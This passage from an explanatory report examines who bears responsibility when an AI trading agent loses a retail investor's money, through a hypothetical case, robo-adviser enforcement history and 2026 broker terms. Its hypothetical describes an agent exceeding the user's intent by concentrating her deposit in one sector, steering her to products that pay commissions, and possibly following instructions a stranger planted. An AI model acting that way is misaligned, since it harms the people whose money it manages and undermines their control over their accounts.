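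According to FINRA's guidance, FINRA and the SEC have held that brokers who trade for customers without informing them have implicitly recommended those trades. By the same reasoning, a broker whose own agent chose Maya's stocks has recommended them, even though the agent never suggested them to her and she first saw them in the log. This is an inference, because the precedents concern human brokers, not an agent that the customer switched on herself.

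If the broker's agent had continuing control of the account, the Advisers Act would probably fit better. The broker might argue that Maya limited the agent's discretion by asking for moderate risk. But that is hardly a specific limit, since the agent could still choose among thousands of stocks and decide when to buy them.

In the invented case, though, the agent comes from another company. The broker suggested nothing and received what looked like an ordinary order from its customer, so it can argue that it owed Maya no more than execution-only service. The deployer can argue that the agent is her tool and that its trades are her own decisions. If both arguments succeeded, Maya would be an observer who makes none of the investment choices but gets only the protection given to customers who choose their own investments.

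The deployer's argument is weaker if it charges users for choosing their investments, because it then comes close to the Advisers Act's description of an adviser. The SEC's 2019 interpretation expressly covers automated advisers, and Caiazza, Rosenblum and Sartain, in *Investment Advisers’ Fiduciary Duties*, conclude that an adviser is responsible for every decision its AI program makes. A company selling a general-purpose agent, which Maya happened to use for trading, would have a stronger argument that it is not an adviser. In that case, it may be that neither the broker nor the company that received her message owes her a professional's duty of care under securities law.

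Regulation Best Interest also requires a broker to reduce incentives that could lead an individual employee to favour the firm, but it allows the broker to deal with many of its own conflicts through disclosure. Software earns no bonus, so the duty to reduce staff incentives might not apply if a broker's commissions influenced how its AI agent ranked investments. The broker would still have to disclose the conflict and could not put its own interest first.

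### What a client can sign away

Under the SEC's interpretation, an adviser and a client can agree to limit the adviser's work, for example to a single financial plan or to quarterly reviews of the portfolio, if the adviser explains the arrangement fully and the client gives informed consent. Maya could hire an adviser to manage $5,000 and leave the deposit alone.

An adviser and client cannot agree that the adviser owes no fiduciary duty. The SEC rejects contracts that say the adviser is not a fiduciary, waive all conflicts of interest, or waive any specific obligation under the Investment Advisers Act. The SEC's earlier draft had said more broadly that nobody could "disclose or negotiate away" the duty. A committee of the American Bar Association objected that this cast doubt on ordinary agreements about an adviser's services, and the SEC revised the wording to prohibit general waivers.

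Whether a client has limited the adviser's work or waived the adviser's duty depends partly on how specific the client's consent is. The SEC quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US agency law, which explains that a client can assess the risks of a particular transaction before approving it but cannot foresee how an adviser might exploit a broad release. Maya would face a similar problem if she agreed in advance to whatever the AI agent decided.

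An adviser can obtain a client's informed consent to a conflict of interest without checking that the particular client understood the disclosure, and the client can consent implicitly by continuing to use the service. But the adviser cannot rely on that consent if it knew or should have known that the client did not understand the conflict. If a conflict is too complicated to explain to a retail client, the adviser must eliminate it or reduce it to something the client can understand.

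Some contracts leave the duty in place but include a hedge clause, which limits the adviser's liability for breaching it. One such clause, described by the law firm Stradley Ronon (2024), disclaimed liability for conduct that the adviser believed in good faith to be in the client's best interests, unless the conduct was grossly negligent or worse. Reading that clause, Maya might conclude that she had no claim in version A, because an ordinary careless misreading is not gross negligence. According to the SEC, an adviser can rarely, if ever, lawfully use a hedge clause to disclaim liability to a retail client for claims that the client cannot waive.

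On 30 October 2026 the SEC announced a settlement with Snowden Capital Advisors, an investment adviser with about $8.9 billion under management. According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026), the SEC found that hedge clauses in the firm's retail contracts could lead clients to believe they had given up rights they cannot waive. Snowden had adopted a policy against problematic clauses but had not changed its contracts. The SEC also found that the firm had not adequately disclosed conflicts of interest arising from money its affiliated broker received on margin loans and clients' cash.

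Snowden agreed to pay about $364,590 without admitting or denying the findings. The total includes $226,317 in gains, $38,273 in interest and a $100,000 penalty, and is intended for affected clients. The payment covers the conflicts as well as the clauses, so the settlement does not show what clients could recover for negligent advice.

Adding a sentence that preserves the client's rights may not make a hedge clause acceptable to the SEC. In January 2026 the SEC settled with two affiliated advisers whose contract said that clients kept their rights under securities law. McDermott's *SEC targets investment advisory agreements with latest settlement* reports that the clause still excluded liability for ordinary negligence. The firms revised their agreement twice, but Simpson Thacher's *SEC Settles with Two Advisers for Anti-Fraud, Assignment and Custody Violations* (2026) notes that the SEC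 found the later changes inadequate too. In an earlier case against Comprehensive Capital Management, described on JD Supra, SEC staff saw no evidence that retail clients would understand a sentence preserving their rights.

Brokers face similar limits. FINRA does not let them disclaim their responsibilities under the suitability rule, and federal law voids agreements to waive compliance with Regulation Best Interest. In the UK, investment firms cannot contract out of the duties they owe clients under the FCA's rules. A software company outside all these regimes has more freedom to disclaim responsibility, although ordinary contract and consumer law still apply to its terms.

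### Lighter or heavier duties

Heavier duties raise an adviser's costs, and small accounts bring in little revenue. An adviser who charged 1 per cent a year would earn $200 from Maya's $20,000, which might pay for an hour or two of a professional's time. An adviser who had to question her thoroughly and monitor her portfolio might turn her away. The SEC (2019) acknowledged that some clients could lose access to advice about complex products if meeting its standard made those products less profitable for advisers.

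*Evolving Standards of Care* (2024), an outline by the US law firm Armstrong Teasdale, finds that the standards for brokers and advisers are converging but still differ enough to burden firms that have to follow several of them.

Some investors also want to make their own decisions and pay only to have them carried out. The SEC defends separate standards for brokers and advisers partly because they give investors a choice of services and ways to pay. Hester Peirce, who left the commission in October 2026, argued for personal responsibility more bluntly, saying "The government is never your mom" in Law360's *Exit Interview*.

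Supporters of stricter duties doubt that retail investors know which service they have chosen. Before the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest, the finance professor Ron Rhoades worried that brokers could give almost any advice without becoming fiduciaries. He described the SEC's informal position to InvestmentNews as "Pretty much any advice is acceptable" (*SEC to tackle thorny topic*). State regulators have also pressed for their own standard. Their association proposed a revised rule for brokers in November 2024, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *How Should You Care* (2025).

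The objection about cost is weaker for an AI agent than for a human adviser, at least for the failure in version A. A human has to spend time on each client, but software can ask every user which goal comes first at almost no extra cost. Continuous monitoring is also much cheaper for software. A duty to question users would do more good if it fell on the deployer rather than the broker, because the broker would have to interrupt many customers who knew exactly what they were buying.

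## How robo-advisers were regulated and what went wrong

The history of robo-advisers is the closest precedent for an agent like Maya's. Retail investors let software manage their accounts long before AI agents could trade. Robo-advisers are registered investment advisers that manage clients' money mainly by algorithm, usually with authority to trade without asking first. In the US, they owe clients the same fiduciary duty as human advisers.

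### From questionnaire to portfolio

A new client fills in an online questionnaire about matters such as age, income, goals and attitude to losses. The software turns the answers into a risk score or similar measure and uses it to choose a preset mix of investments, called a model portfolio. The mix is mostly exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade like shares and typically hold many securities.

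Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), a law firm's collection of documents on automated advice, includes three questionnaires that FINRA had reviewed. One asked clients how many years it would be before they needed the money. Another asked what they would do if their portfolio lost 10 per cent in a month, with answers ranging from selling everything to buying more.

The software then rebalances the portfolio, which means trading to keep the mix of funds close to its target. Suppose it puts $12,000 of a $20,000 account into stock funds and $8,000 into bond funds, and stocks rise by a quarter. The account is now worth $23,000, and stocks make up just over 65 per cent of it instead of 60. If the firm lets the mix drift by no more than 5 percentage points, the software sells $1,200 of stock funds and buys bond funds with the money.

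Many robo-advisers also offer tax-loss harvesting. The software sells a fund that has fallen below its purchase price and buys a similar one. The client keeps roughly the same investments but can use the loss to reduce a tax bill. US tax law disallows the loss from a "wash sale", in which the investor buys the same or a substantially identical security within 30 days of the sale.

Clients of a robo-adviser are observers in Mills's sense, because they do not approve individual trades. But people at the firm wrote the rules that produce those trades. Given answers like Maya's, a well-designed robo-adviser would probably have kept the deposit in cash or short-term bonds. It might not have had a single-sector fund available to buy.

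### Whether an algorithm can be a fiduciary

In March 2016 Kara Stein, an SEC commissioner, asked at a conference what a fiduciary duty would mean to a robo-adviser. InvestmentNews' *Can robo-advisers be fiduciaries?* also quoted Aaron Klein, chief executive of the software company Riskalyze, who said robo-advisers would be giving real advice once they could tell a client with $10,000 to pay off student loans instead of investing.

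On 1 April 2016 the Massachusetts Securities Division warned in a policy statement, reprinted by Morgan Lewis, that fully automated robo-advisers "may be inherently unable" to meet the duties of a state-registered adviser. These services relied on a brief questionnaire, did not verify the answers, and typically did not ask about money held elsewhere. Clients had to report changes in their circumstances and decide for themselves whether the service suited them.

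The regulator also objected to the firms' contracts. One made the client responsible for determining that the investments were in the client's best interests. Many required clients to indemnify the firm for losses in the account. Massachusetts would let an adviser narrow its services by contract but not eliminate the core fiduciary relationship.

The regulator objected to how the firms had designed their services. In a footnote, it accepted that an internet-based adviser could comply with the law and that contact with a human did not guarantee compliance. The statement did not cover firms registered with the SEC, which included most of the popular robo-advisers. The Massachusetts Securities Division's *2016 Mid-Year Newsletter* (2016) described the statement as guidance for firms that might apply to register with the state.

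A second statement, in July 2016, covered human advisers who passed clients' portfolios to an outside robo-adviser. They had to name the robo-adviser, disclose both sets of fees and explain what they added to its service. If clients could hire the robo-adviser directly, the human adviser had to tell them so.

Lightbourne (2017), in *Algorithms & Fiduciaries*, observed that few legal concepts seem as "human" as the trusted fiduciary. Ji (2017), in *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries*, replied that sceptics were asking more of robo-advisers than the law required of traditional advisers. Ji argued that robo-advisers could meet the legal standard and that regulators should focus on robo-advisers' conflicts of interest rather than the quality of their advice.

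The dispute was partly about how far an adviser must go to find facts the client has not offered. A client with expensive debts may answer every question truthfully and still get bad advice if none of the questions are about debt.

The SEC (2017) confirmed in February 2017 that the Advisers Act's fiduciary obligations applied in full to the robo-advisers it registers. At the same time, its staff published guidance on disclosure, questionnaires and compliance. They suggested that firms consider telling clients that an algorithm manages their accounts, what the algorithm assumes, and how closely people oversee it. They also suggested considering whether a firm's questions gather enough information to support suitable advice.

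Two of the staff's suggestions fit Maya's case closely. One was that software could alert clients to inconsistent answers, or flag those answers for the firm to follow up. This could have caught the mismatch between "Grow this" and the deposit in version A. The other was that firms should explain conflicts of interest. The staff's example, which is close to version B, was an outside company that supplies the algorithm at a discount, while the algorithm directs clients into products that earn that company a fee.

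The guidance suggested that firms test their code before and after deploying it, and oversee any outside company that develops it. Under this approach, a registered adviser still owes its duty to clients even if software made the decision or another company wrote the software.

### Four cases

The SEC brought its first enforcement actions against robo-advisers in December 2018, including one against Wealthfront. The table sets out that case and three later ones. All four firms settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

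| Firm | Conduct | Effect on clients | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront (2018) | Falsely said it monitored accounts to avoid wash sales | Wash sales in at least 31% of enrolled accounts | $250,000 |
| SoFi Wealth (2021) | Moved clients into its parent's funds without disclosing the conflict | Tax consequences for many clients, among about 20,000 accounts | $300,000 |
| Schwab (2022) | Did not disclose that it set cash holdings to earn revenue | Lower returns under most market conditions | About $187 million |
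| Betterment (2023) | Misdescribed its tax-loss harvesting and made coding errors | About $4 million in lost potential tax benefits | $9 million |

### False statements

From October 2012 to May 2016, Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid any transaction that might trigger a wash sale. Its software did not do this, and rebalancing or a trade the client ordered could trigger one. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018) found wash sales in almost a third of the enrolled accounts, though wash sales made up only about 2.3 per cent of the tax losses harvested between 2014 and 2016.

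Betterment's main false statement was that its software scanned each account for losses every trading day. This was generally true until January 2016, when the firm switched to alternate days because of constraints on trading volume. Some of its marketing still described daily scans more than three years later. The SEC found that the change cost about 25,000 clients roughly $1.9 million in potential tax benefits, or about $76 each (*In the Matter of Betterment LLC*, 2023). When the firm made the change, it had no procedure for checking its disclosures against new code.

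Betterment also failed to explain a limit on tax-loss harvesting for clients who combined its own portfolio with one from an outside manager. The two portfolios could contain the same ETFs, so selling a fund in one and buying it in the other could create a wash sale. To avoid this, the software did not harvest some losses, but clients couldn't take that into account when choosing their portfolios. At least 3,200 accounts lost a total of about $1 million in potential benefits.

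### Hidden conflicts

On 12 April 2019, SoFi Wealth sold ETFs in about 20,000 client accounts and put the proceeds into two new ETFs sponsored by its parent company. The SEC (2021) found that SoFi Wealth had not told clients that it preferred its parent's funds or was using their money to market the SoFi brand. It had also planned to give the new funds a large investment on their second day of trading, which made them more liquid and more attractive to the market. The sales had tax consequences for many clients, which SoFi Wealth had not considered. Its $300,000 penalty came to about $15 per account.

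Schwab advertised its robo-adviser as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. It put part of each portfolio in cash, deposited the cash at its own bank, lent it out at a higher interest rate than it paid clients, and kept the difference. It told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash they held. But Seward & Kissel, a law firm, explains that managers had set the cash levels in advance to meet revenue targets. Schwab's internal models showed that the cash would usually reduce clients' returns by about as much as an advisory fee would have.

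Schwab had earned almost $46 million from the arrangement by 2018. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the conduct lasted from March 2015 to November 2018. Under the settlement, Schwab had to give up the profit and pay $5.6 million in interest and a $135 million penalty. The company said the whole $186.5 million would go into a fund for affected investors.

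That total is about four times what Schwab had earned, so a firm that put its chance of being caught below one in four could still expect to profit from similar conduct. Clients also sued, but in June 2022 a federal judge in California dismissed their class action, which put their missed gains at up to $500 million, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine*.

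Wealthfront had a smaller conflict of interest. It paid bloggers about $97,000 for referring new clients without making the required disclosures, and it retweeted praise from its own employees and investors without mentioning their financial interest.

### Faulty code

Betterment also made two coding errors that turned off tax-loss harvesting for clients who had chosen it. One began in April 2016, when two client databases stopped working together properly, and it affected at least 150 accounts. The other affected more than 600 joint trust accounts from November 2015 to June 2018. The two errors cost at least 700 accounts about $1.1 million in potential benefits, an average of nearly $1,600 each.

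Betterment learned of the trust account error only because a client asked questions, and of the database error only because an outside investment adviser did. It told clients affected by the database error that they might have missed opportunities in 2018, although it had determined that the problem had lasted nearly three years. It paid some of them partial compensation for 2018 and nothing for the earlier years.

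In July 2018 Betterment amended its advisory contract to disclaim liability for failing to harvest a particular loss at a particular time, but did not notify existing clients. The contract allowed the firm to change the terms without advance notice and required clients to check its website for changes. The SEC found that making material changes in this way breached the firm's fiduciary duty.

According to PLANADVISER, Betterment said the problems involved less than 1 per cent of the losses it had harvested since 2014, and that it expected the median payout to be under $100. Its $9 million penalty, which also went into a fund for clients, was more than twice the $4 million those clients had lost.

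These cases leave version A largely untested. The SEC based them mainly on misleading statements, undisclosed conflicts and poor procedures, and it treated Betterment's coding errors as part of those failures. SoFi Wealth's neglect of taxes comes closest to careless investing, but that case also involved a conflict of interest. The SEC did not decide in any of these cases what a firm owes a client if it describes its software honestly and tests it properly but still buys the wrong investment.

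### What examiners found in 2021

SEC examiners found similar problems across the industry. The SEC's *Observations from Examinations of Advisers that Provide Electronic Investment Advice* (November 2021) warned firms about common failures. Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021) explains that the examiners had looked at how these firms met their fiduciary duties and how they operated.

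Nearly all the robo-advisers that the SEC's staff examined received a deficiency letter, which lists problems for a firm to correct. Many had no policies for checking that their algorithms worked as intended or that rebalancing happened as described, according to CSS's *SEC Staff Issues Risk Alert on Robo-Advisers*. The staff had suggested such policies more than four years earlier. National Law Review also reports that some firms improperly restricted withdrawals or did not tell clients in writing about changes to their accounts.

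Some firms had not registered correctly. SEC rules let small advisers register with the agency rather than a state if they operate through an interactive website. Sidley's *SEC Identifies Deficiencies From its Electronic Investment Advice Initiative* (2021) reports that nearly half of the firms using this exemption were not eligible for it.

Most firms lacked adequate controls even though they owed clients a full fiduciary duty. These findings don't show how often robo-advisers caused harm, because a deficiency letter does not mean that clients lost money.

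### Who gained from automated advice

Enforcement cases cover only failures. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied what happened to investors' portfolios when a large Indian broker introduced an automated tool that analysed a customer's existing stocks and proposed a better-balanced portfolio. The customer could then make all the trades with one click, which makes the customer an approver in Mills's terms.

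People who choose a new tool may differ from those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups could mislead. The broker's staff had telephoned customers to promote the tool, so the researchers also compared customers who took the call and used the tool with similar customers whom the staff had called but not reached.

The results depended on how well customers had diversified before adopting the tool. Those with fewer than about five stocks ended up with more diversified and less volatile portfolios, and their returns improved. Those with more than about ten stocks gained little diversification and traded more, but their average performance did not improve. Both groups became less prone to some common biases, such as selling winning stocks too early and holding on to losing ones.

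Rossi and Utkus found a similar pattern in *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, a study of a large US service that combined software with human advisers. Clients who had previously managed their own money moved towards low-cost index funds and took less risk for the return they earned. People with little investing experience gained the most, as did those who had held a lot of cash or traded heavily.

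These studies matter for liability because they show what some users would have done without the software. If a liability rule drove automated advice off the market, the investors with the worst portfolios would lose the most. But the benefit came largely from diversification, and Maya's agent did the opposite by putting 80 per cent of her money into one sector. The studies covered services that spread money across funds, so they are not evidence that an agent choosing individual stocks would bring the same benefit.

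### The 2023 proposal on conflicts

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter rule for brokers and advisers, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, under which disclosure and consent would not have been enough. Firms would have had to examine the technology they used with investors and identify any way it took the firm's own interests into account. If the technology put those interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

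Suppose software scores each fund by adding half the firm's commission to the expected benefit to the client. Fund X has a benefit of 10 and pays no commission, so it scores 10. Fund Y has a benefit of 8 and pays a commission of 6, so it scores 11 and ranks first. Disclosing the commission doesn't change the ranking. X would rank first if the firm eliminated the conflict by removing the commission from the score, or neutralised it by using the commission only to choose between funds that are equally good for the client.

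The SEC reasoned that software can spread a conflict of interest to many investors quickly. It also doubted that disclosure could keep up with technology that interacts with investors often, adapts to their behaviour and may be too complex to explain. The proposal covered recommendations, and could also have applied to an app's design or notifications if they were meant to influence how people invested.

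The commission voted three to two to publish the proposal, with Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissenting. They and the industry's trade associations objected that the definition of covered technology was so broad that it could include ordinary spreadsheets. Firms might have had to test and document harmless tools, or stop using them. Peirce also objected to abandoning the principle that investors can make their own decisions once they have the facts. Opponents argued that Regulation Best Interest and advisers' fiduciary duty already dealt with harmful conflicts.

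Opponents could say that existing law returned $187 million to clients in the Schwab case. But the SEC's case rested on misleading disclosures, so Schwab might have been able to keep the cash holdings if it had explained them fully. Supporters could reply that, even then, many clients would not have understood what they were giving up.

On 12 June 2025, under a new chair, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. It said it did not intend to issue final rules based on them and would issue a new proposal if it decided to act. Advisers and brokers can therefore still rely on disclosure to address many of the conflicts of interest in their software, within the limits of their existing duties.

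Even if the SEC had adopted the rule, it would have applied only to brokers and registered advisers, so a deployer that was neither could have steered Maya as in version B without breaking it.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

The robo-adviser model gives users one company to hold responsible. Betterment asked the questions, wrote the software, described the service and had discretion over the account, and an affiliate handled the trades. When something went wrong, the SEC could bring a case against Betterment without first working out which company had caused the problem. In Maya's case, the developer, the deployer and the broker share those functions. Holding one company responsible would work there only if the law treated one of them, most naturally the deployer, as her adviser.

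A narrow choice of investments also limited the damage. Betterment's failures cost the affected accounts an average of about $160 each, because the software was choosing between similar, diversified funds and the customers lost only a tax benefit. Maya's agent could choose almost anything her broker sold, and one decision cost her $8,000. A deployer could restore some of this protection by restricting the agent to diversified funds or capping how much it can put into one sector, though this would make the agent less useful to people who want it to trade freely.

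Fixed rules made the harm to clients easier to measure. To estimate the cost of Betterment's change, an investigator could apply the daily scanning rule to past prices and see which tax losses the software would have harvested. An agent built on a language model may give different answers to the same request, and the developer may have changed the model since the trade. Running Maya's message again would therefore not reliably show why the agent bought those stocks or what a properly working agent would have bought.

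Investigators would therefore depend much more on records from the time of the trade. The SEC found that, for more than a year and a half, Betterment had not kept accurate records even of which clients had turned on tax-loss harvesting. A deployer's records of Maya's trade would also have to identify which version of the model the agent used.

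## What the terms of AI trading agents say about losses

Robo-advisers' clients dealt with one company, which had accepted an adviser's duties. The terms of the US brokers that launched AI trading agents in 2026 instead leave the customer responsible for what the agent does, no matter who built it.

### The products launched in 2026

Four US brokers launched AI trading tools within three months. According to Finder's *What is agentic trading*, Public launched its tool on 31 March, followed by Robinhood on 27 May, Webull on 11 June and SoFi on 23 June.

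Robinhood and Webull let customers link an outside company's agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to their brokerage accounts. Public and SoFi keep the AI inside their own apps, according to Finder, a comparison site that earns money from some of the firms it lists. Mills counted Public among the platforms that accept customers' own agents, so Public may offer both. SoFi's tool, Composer, carries out predefined strategies that the customer has reviewed, so it is closer to a standing order than to an agent that decides for itself.

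Robinhood has since adopted both designs. In September 2026 it announced Robinhood Agents, which customers set up inside its app by choosing a model. Finder reports that about 200,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for agents, with $1.6 billion in trades. In early July Robinhood had just over 70,000 of these accounts, out of 27.7 million customers, according to The Information.

Brokers elsewhere have built similar connections. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) names ThinkMarkets, IG Group and eToro, and counts ten major brokers and platforms with open connections, nine of which accept Claude. A flaw in one model could therefore cause losses at many brokers at once.

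With an open connection, the company behind Claude or ChatGPT is usually both the developer and the deployer, and the broker is only the platform. With an in-app agent, the broker is the deployer as well as the platform. It would receive Maya's message about her deposit directly, so it could no longer argue that it had seen only an order.

### How an order reaches the broker

Robinhood's open connection uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI agents use external apps and services. The customer gives the agent a link, logs in, opens a separate account for the agent and puts money into it. According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, the agent can then look up balances and prices, and simulate, place and cancel orders.

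When the agent simulates an order, it receives any warnings that Robinhood attaches to the trade. Maya sees those warnings only if the agent passes them on to her.

According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can trade only in its own account but can read the balances, holdings and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, so it could check whether Maya had other savings at Robinhood. At launch, agents could trade only shares. Finder reports that Robinhood later added options and cryptocurrency, although agents still cannot place options orders with several parts or transfer cryptocurrency out.

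One of Robinhood's sample requests is for a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. Robinhood also gives the example of an investor who believes in semiconductors and has an agent build a portfolio around them. Putting most of an account into one sector, as Maya's agent did, is therefore close to a use Robinhood advertises. A broker that saw only the order would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

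### The customer's risk and the customer's controls

Robinhood tells customers that when an agent places orders, "all investment decisions are yours". It warns that agents can make errors, misinterpret instructions, act on outdated information and behave unexpectedly. In its launch announcement, Robinhood (2026) added that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents. Customers have to watch their own accounts and make sure the agent is working as intended.

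In return, customers get a set of controls. The separate account is the most useful of them for someone in Maya's position. If she had put $5,000 in it and kept $15,000 elsewhere, the agent could not have spent her deposit. This only protects customers who see the need for it before the agent starts. The protection is also weaker if the account allows borrowing to invest, because losses can then exceed the money in it.

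Robinhood also sends a notification whenever the agent trades and shows its activity in the app. Maya would have learned of the purchase soon after it happened and could have reversed it. But she would have had to recognise from a list of company names that the stocks were all in one sector.

A customer can disconnect the agent with one tap. That prevents new orders but does not sell what the agent has already bought.

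Requiring approval before each trade would have protected Maya better, but Robinhood introduced approvals unevenly. On the day it launched agentic trading, it also launched a credit card for agents that let cardholders require approval for every purchase. For trades, it promised only that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". A customer could therefore require approval for a $30 dog toy, one of Robinhood's examples for the card, without being guaranteed a preview of a $16,000 share order. Robinhood Agents now ask for approval by default, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*. Finder reports that Robinhood was still gradually rolling out approvals for outside agents.

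Some people doubt that approval can work. The law firm Debevoise expects people to have difficulty reviewing AI recommendations before the opportunity to profit has passed (*Agentic AI in Retail Investing*, 2025). Adoni reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, also considers human review unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading and is thinking about kill switches and circuit breakers instead. This is a good objection for a strategy that depends on trading within seconds, but Maya was saving for eight months, and waiting a day for her answer would have made very little difference.

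Husch Blackwell lawyers writing on LexBlog read Robinhood's terms as suggesting that the user is responsible for any legal violation the agent commits, in addition to investment losses. For example, an agent might place and cancel orders in a pattern that looks like spoofing, the offence of misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The offence depends on intent, and the lawyers find it unclear whose intent would count if the software devised the pattern itself.

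### Agents inside the broker's app

Before releasing its in-app agent, Robinhood tested it on employees under the company's *AI Agent Agreement*, which did not cover customers. Robinhood supplied the agent's tools, memory and connection to the trading system, while a model run by Anthropic generated the responses. The agreement denied that the agent gave investment advice or recommendations and made the employee responsible for the strategy and the trades.

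Robinhood excluded liability for indirect damages, which it defined to include investment losses, as far as the law allowed. A dissatisfied tester's only remedy was to stop using the agent, unless the ordinary customer agreement provided another. The testing terms also preserved the rights that testers already had as customers.

Under one clause, testers who let the agent trade without approval accepted that they might not see quotes, disclosures or confirmations, including some that the law might require Robinhood to show them. They had to look for this information in their accounts afterwards. They also agreed that, as far as the law allowed, they would have no claim against the company for not having seen it. In effect, they consented in advance to trades without the information customers normally need to give meaningful consent.

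Robinhood's public wording does not fit its in-app agents well. The company advertises them above fine print that refers only to "third-party" agents, which it says it does not control or supervise. That description is plausible for an agent a customer brings from elsewhere, but much less so for one Robinhood offers in its own app, especially if Robinhood also supplies the tools and memory, as in the employee test.

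Robinhood also offers an assistant that cannot trade without the customer's confirmation, and a separate service in which a registered adviser manages the account. A customer could therefore invest the same $20,000 under four different sets of terms.

| Robinhood service | Who chooses the investments | Approval of each order | Robinhood's stated role |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-app assistant | The customer, with the assistant's help | Always | Prepares the order, which the customer must check |
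| Outside agent | The agent, following the customer's instructions | Unless the customer has told the agent not to ask | Carries out orders without supervising the agent |
| Robinhood Agents | The agent, following the customer's instructions | On by default | Provides the agent and leaves the customer responsible |
| Managed account | Robinhood's registered adviser | Not required | Manages the account at its own discretion |

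Robinhood's *Advisory Agreement*, which governs the managed account, gives the adviser discretion over the client's investments. The adviser therefore owes the client the fiduciary duty that all registered advisers owe. A customer who turns off approvals for an in-app agent gives up about as much control as a managed-account client, but Robinhood does not accept an adviser's duties to that customer.

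### Why SIPC does not cover a bad trade

Robinhood's risk warnings mention that its brokerage companies are members of SIPC, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation. This does not mean that a compensation fund covers the agent's mistakes, though a customer might read it that way.

SIPC protects customers when a member broker fails and their cash or securities are missing. It covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 for cash. It aims to return the cash and securities that customers' accounts should contain, whatever the securities are now worth.

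After the fall in price, Maya's account holds $4,000 in cash and stocks worth $8,000. If her broker collapsed and both were missing, SIPC would try to restore the cash and the same stocks. It would not pay the $8,000 the stocks had already lost. If the broker is still in business and her account contains everything the agent bought, SIPC has nothing to replace. This is true whether the agent misunderstood her, favoured a product that paid a commission or followed instructions a stranger had planted.

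Customers have even less protection for cryptocurrency, which agents at Robinhood can now buy. Robinhood tells customers that SIPC does not protect cryptocurrency held through its crypto company.

### Whether anyone is the adviser

The Husch Blackwell lawyers first ask whether software that chooses or makes trades for a retail user is giving investment advice under the Advisers Act. If it is, someone has to be the adviser, and they say this could be the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to users. They also consider it unsettled whether a firm that builds the route an agent uses to send orders to the market could count as a broker. They expect the SEC to answer these questions case by case through enforcement, and the resulting litigation could take years.

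On 23 June 2026, seven House Democrats put similar questions to SEC chairman Paul Atkins. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Foster (2026), they noted that AI companies had so far operated largely outside securities regulation, even though their systems were making or enabling investment decisions for retail investors. They worried that brokers' disclaimers left it unclear who was responsible, and that a model might lack information about an investor's time horizon or need for cash. Either gap could produce a loss like Maya's.

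In the letter, the members asked 13 questions and requested written answers by 31 July. They asked whether a customer's decision to use an outside agent reduces any of the broker's obligations, including those under Regulation Best Interest. They also asked when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether whoever provides or controls an agent must act in the user's best interest. Other questions were whether the SEC had given any company formal approval or relief before launch, and whether it had required or recommended limits on order and position sizes. The members urged the SEC to return to the issues in its withdrawn 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in software.

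The SEC's examination priorities for its 2027 financial year, released in October, suggest what an agent's provider would face if it were a registered adviser. *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that examiners will check whether financial incentives bias advice and whether an investment's volatility and time horizon fit the client. An obvious case to examine would be an agent that bought stocks from a single sector for someone who needed the money in eight months.

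FINRA has said more about agents, mainly to the brokers that use them. Its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) warned that agents may act beyond what the user intended, that their reasoning may be hard to trace, and that general-purpose agents may lack the knowledge for specialised work. It suggested that firms consider when a person should oversee an agent and how to track and restrict its actions. In the post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, included agents that execute trades among the types that firms were exploring. He noted that the post created no new requirements and that existing rules still apply when firms use AI.

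FINRA's next report, published on 7 December 2026, went further and suggested safeguards including detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. A trading agent could not work under the last of these. If FINRA means it to cover only agents that firms use in their own operations, it does not apply to an agent that a customer connects. It is less clear whether it would then apply to an agent that a broker supplies to its customers.

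Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of Britain's FCA, also wants accountability for regulated activities to remain clear when firms use agents, according to a law-firm note that Damian Carolan of Reed Smith co-wrote.

### The brokers' case and the reply

A Robinhood spokesperson told Adoni that customers alone are responsible for their agents' design and actions. The customer chooses the agent, decides how much money to give it, receives a notice of every trade and can stop the agent at any time. Sophie Gerber, who runs the reporting company TRAction, argued more generally that people who give an agent permission to trade are responsible for its actions as if they had traded themselves. FINRA's *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities* also advises investors to monitor automated trading, even when a regulated firm provides it.

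Brokers can also argue that an official connection is safer than a workaround. Before Robinhood offered an official connection, customers who wanted to use an agent had to rely on workarounds, and an agent that logs in with its user's password may have access to the whole account. If brokers had to pay for every mistake by an outside agent, some would close their official connections, and their customers would return to workarounds.

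Critics reply that responsibility should depend on who can prevent the harm. Christiana Aristidou, a technology lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, expects responsibility to fall on those with capability and control. She rejects "The AI did it" as a broker's excuse for poor surveillance. The House members argued that investors who trade on a registered platform reasonably expect its long-standing protections.

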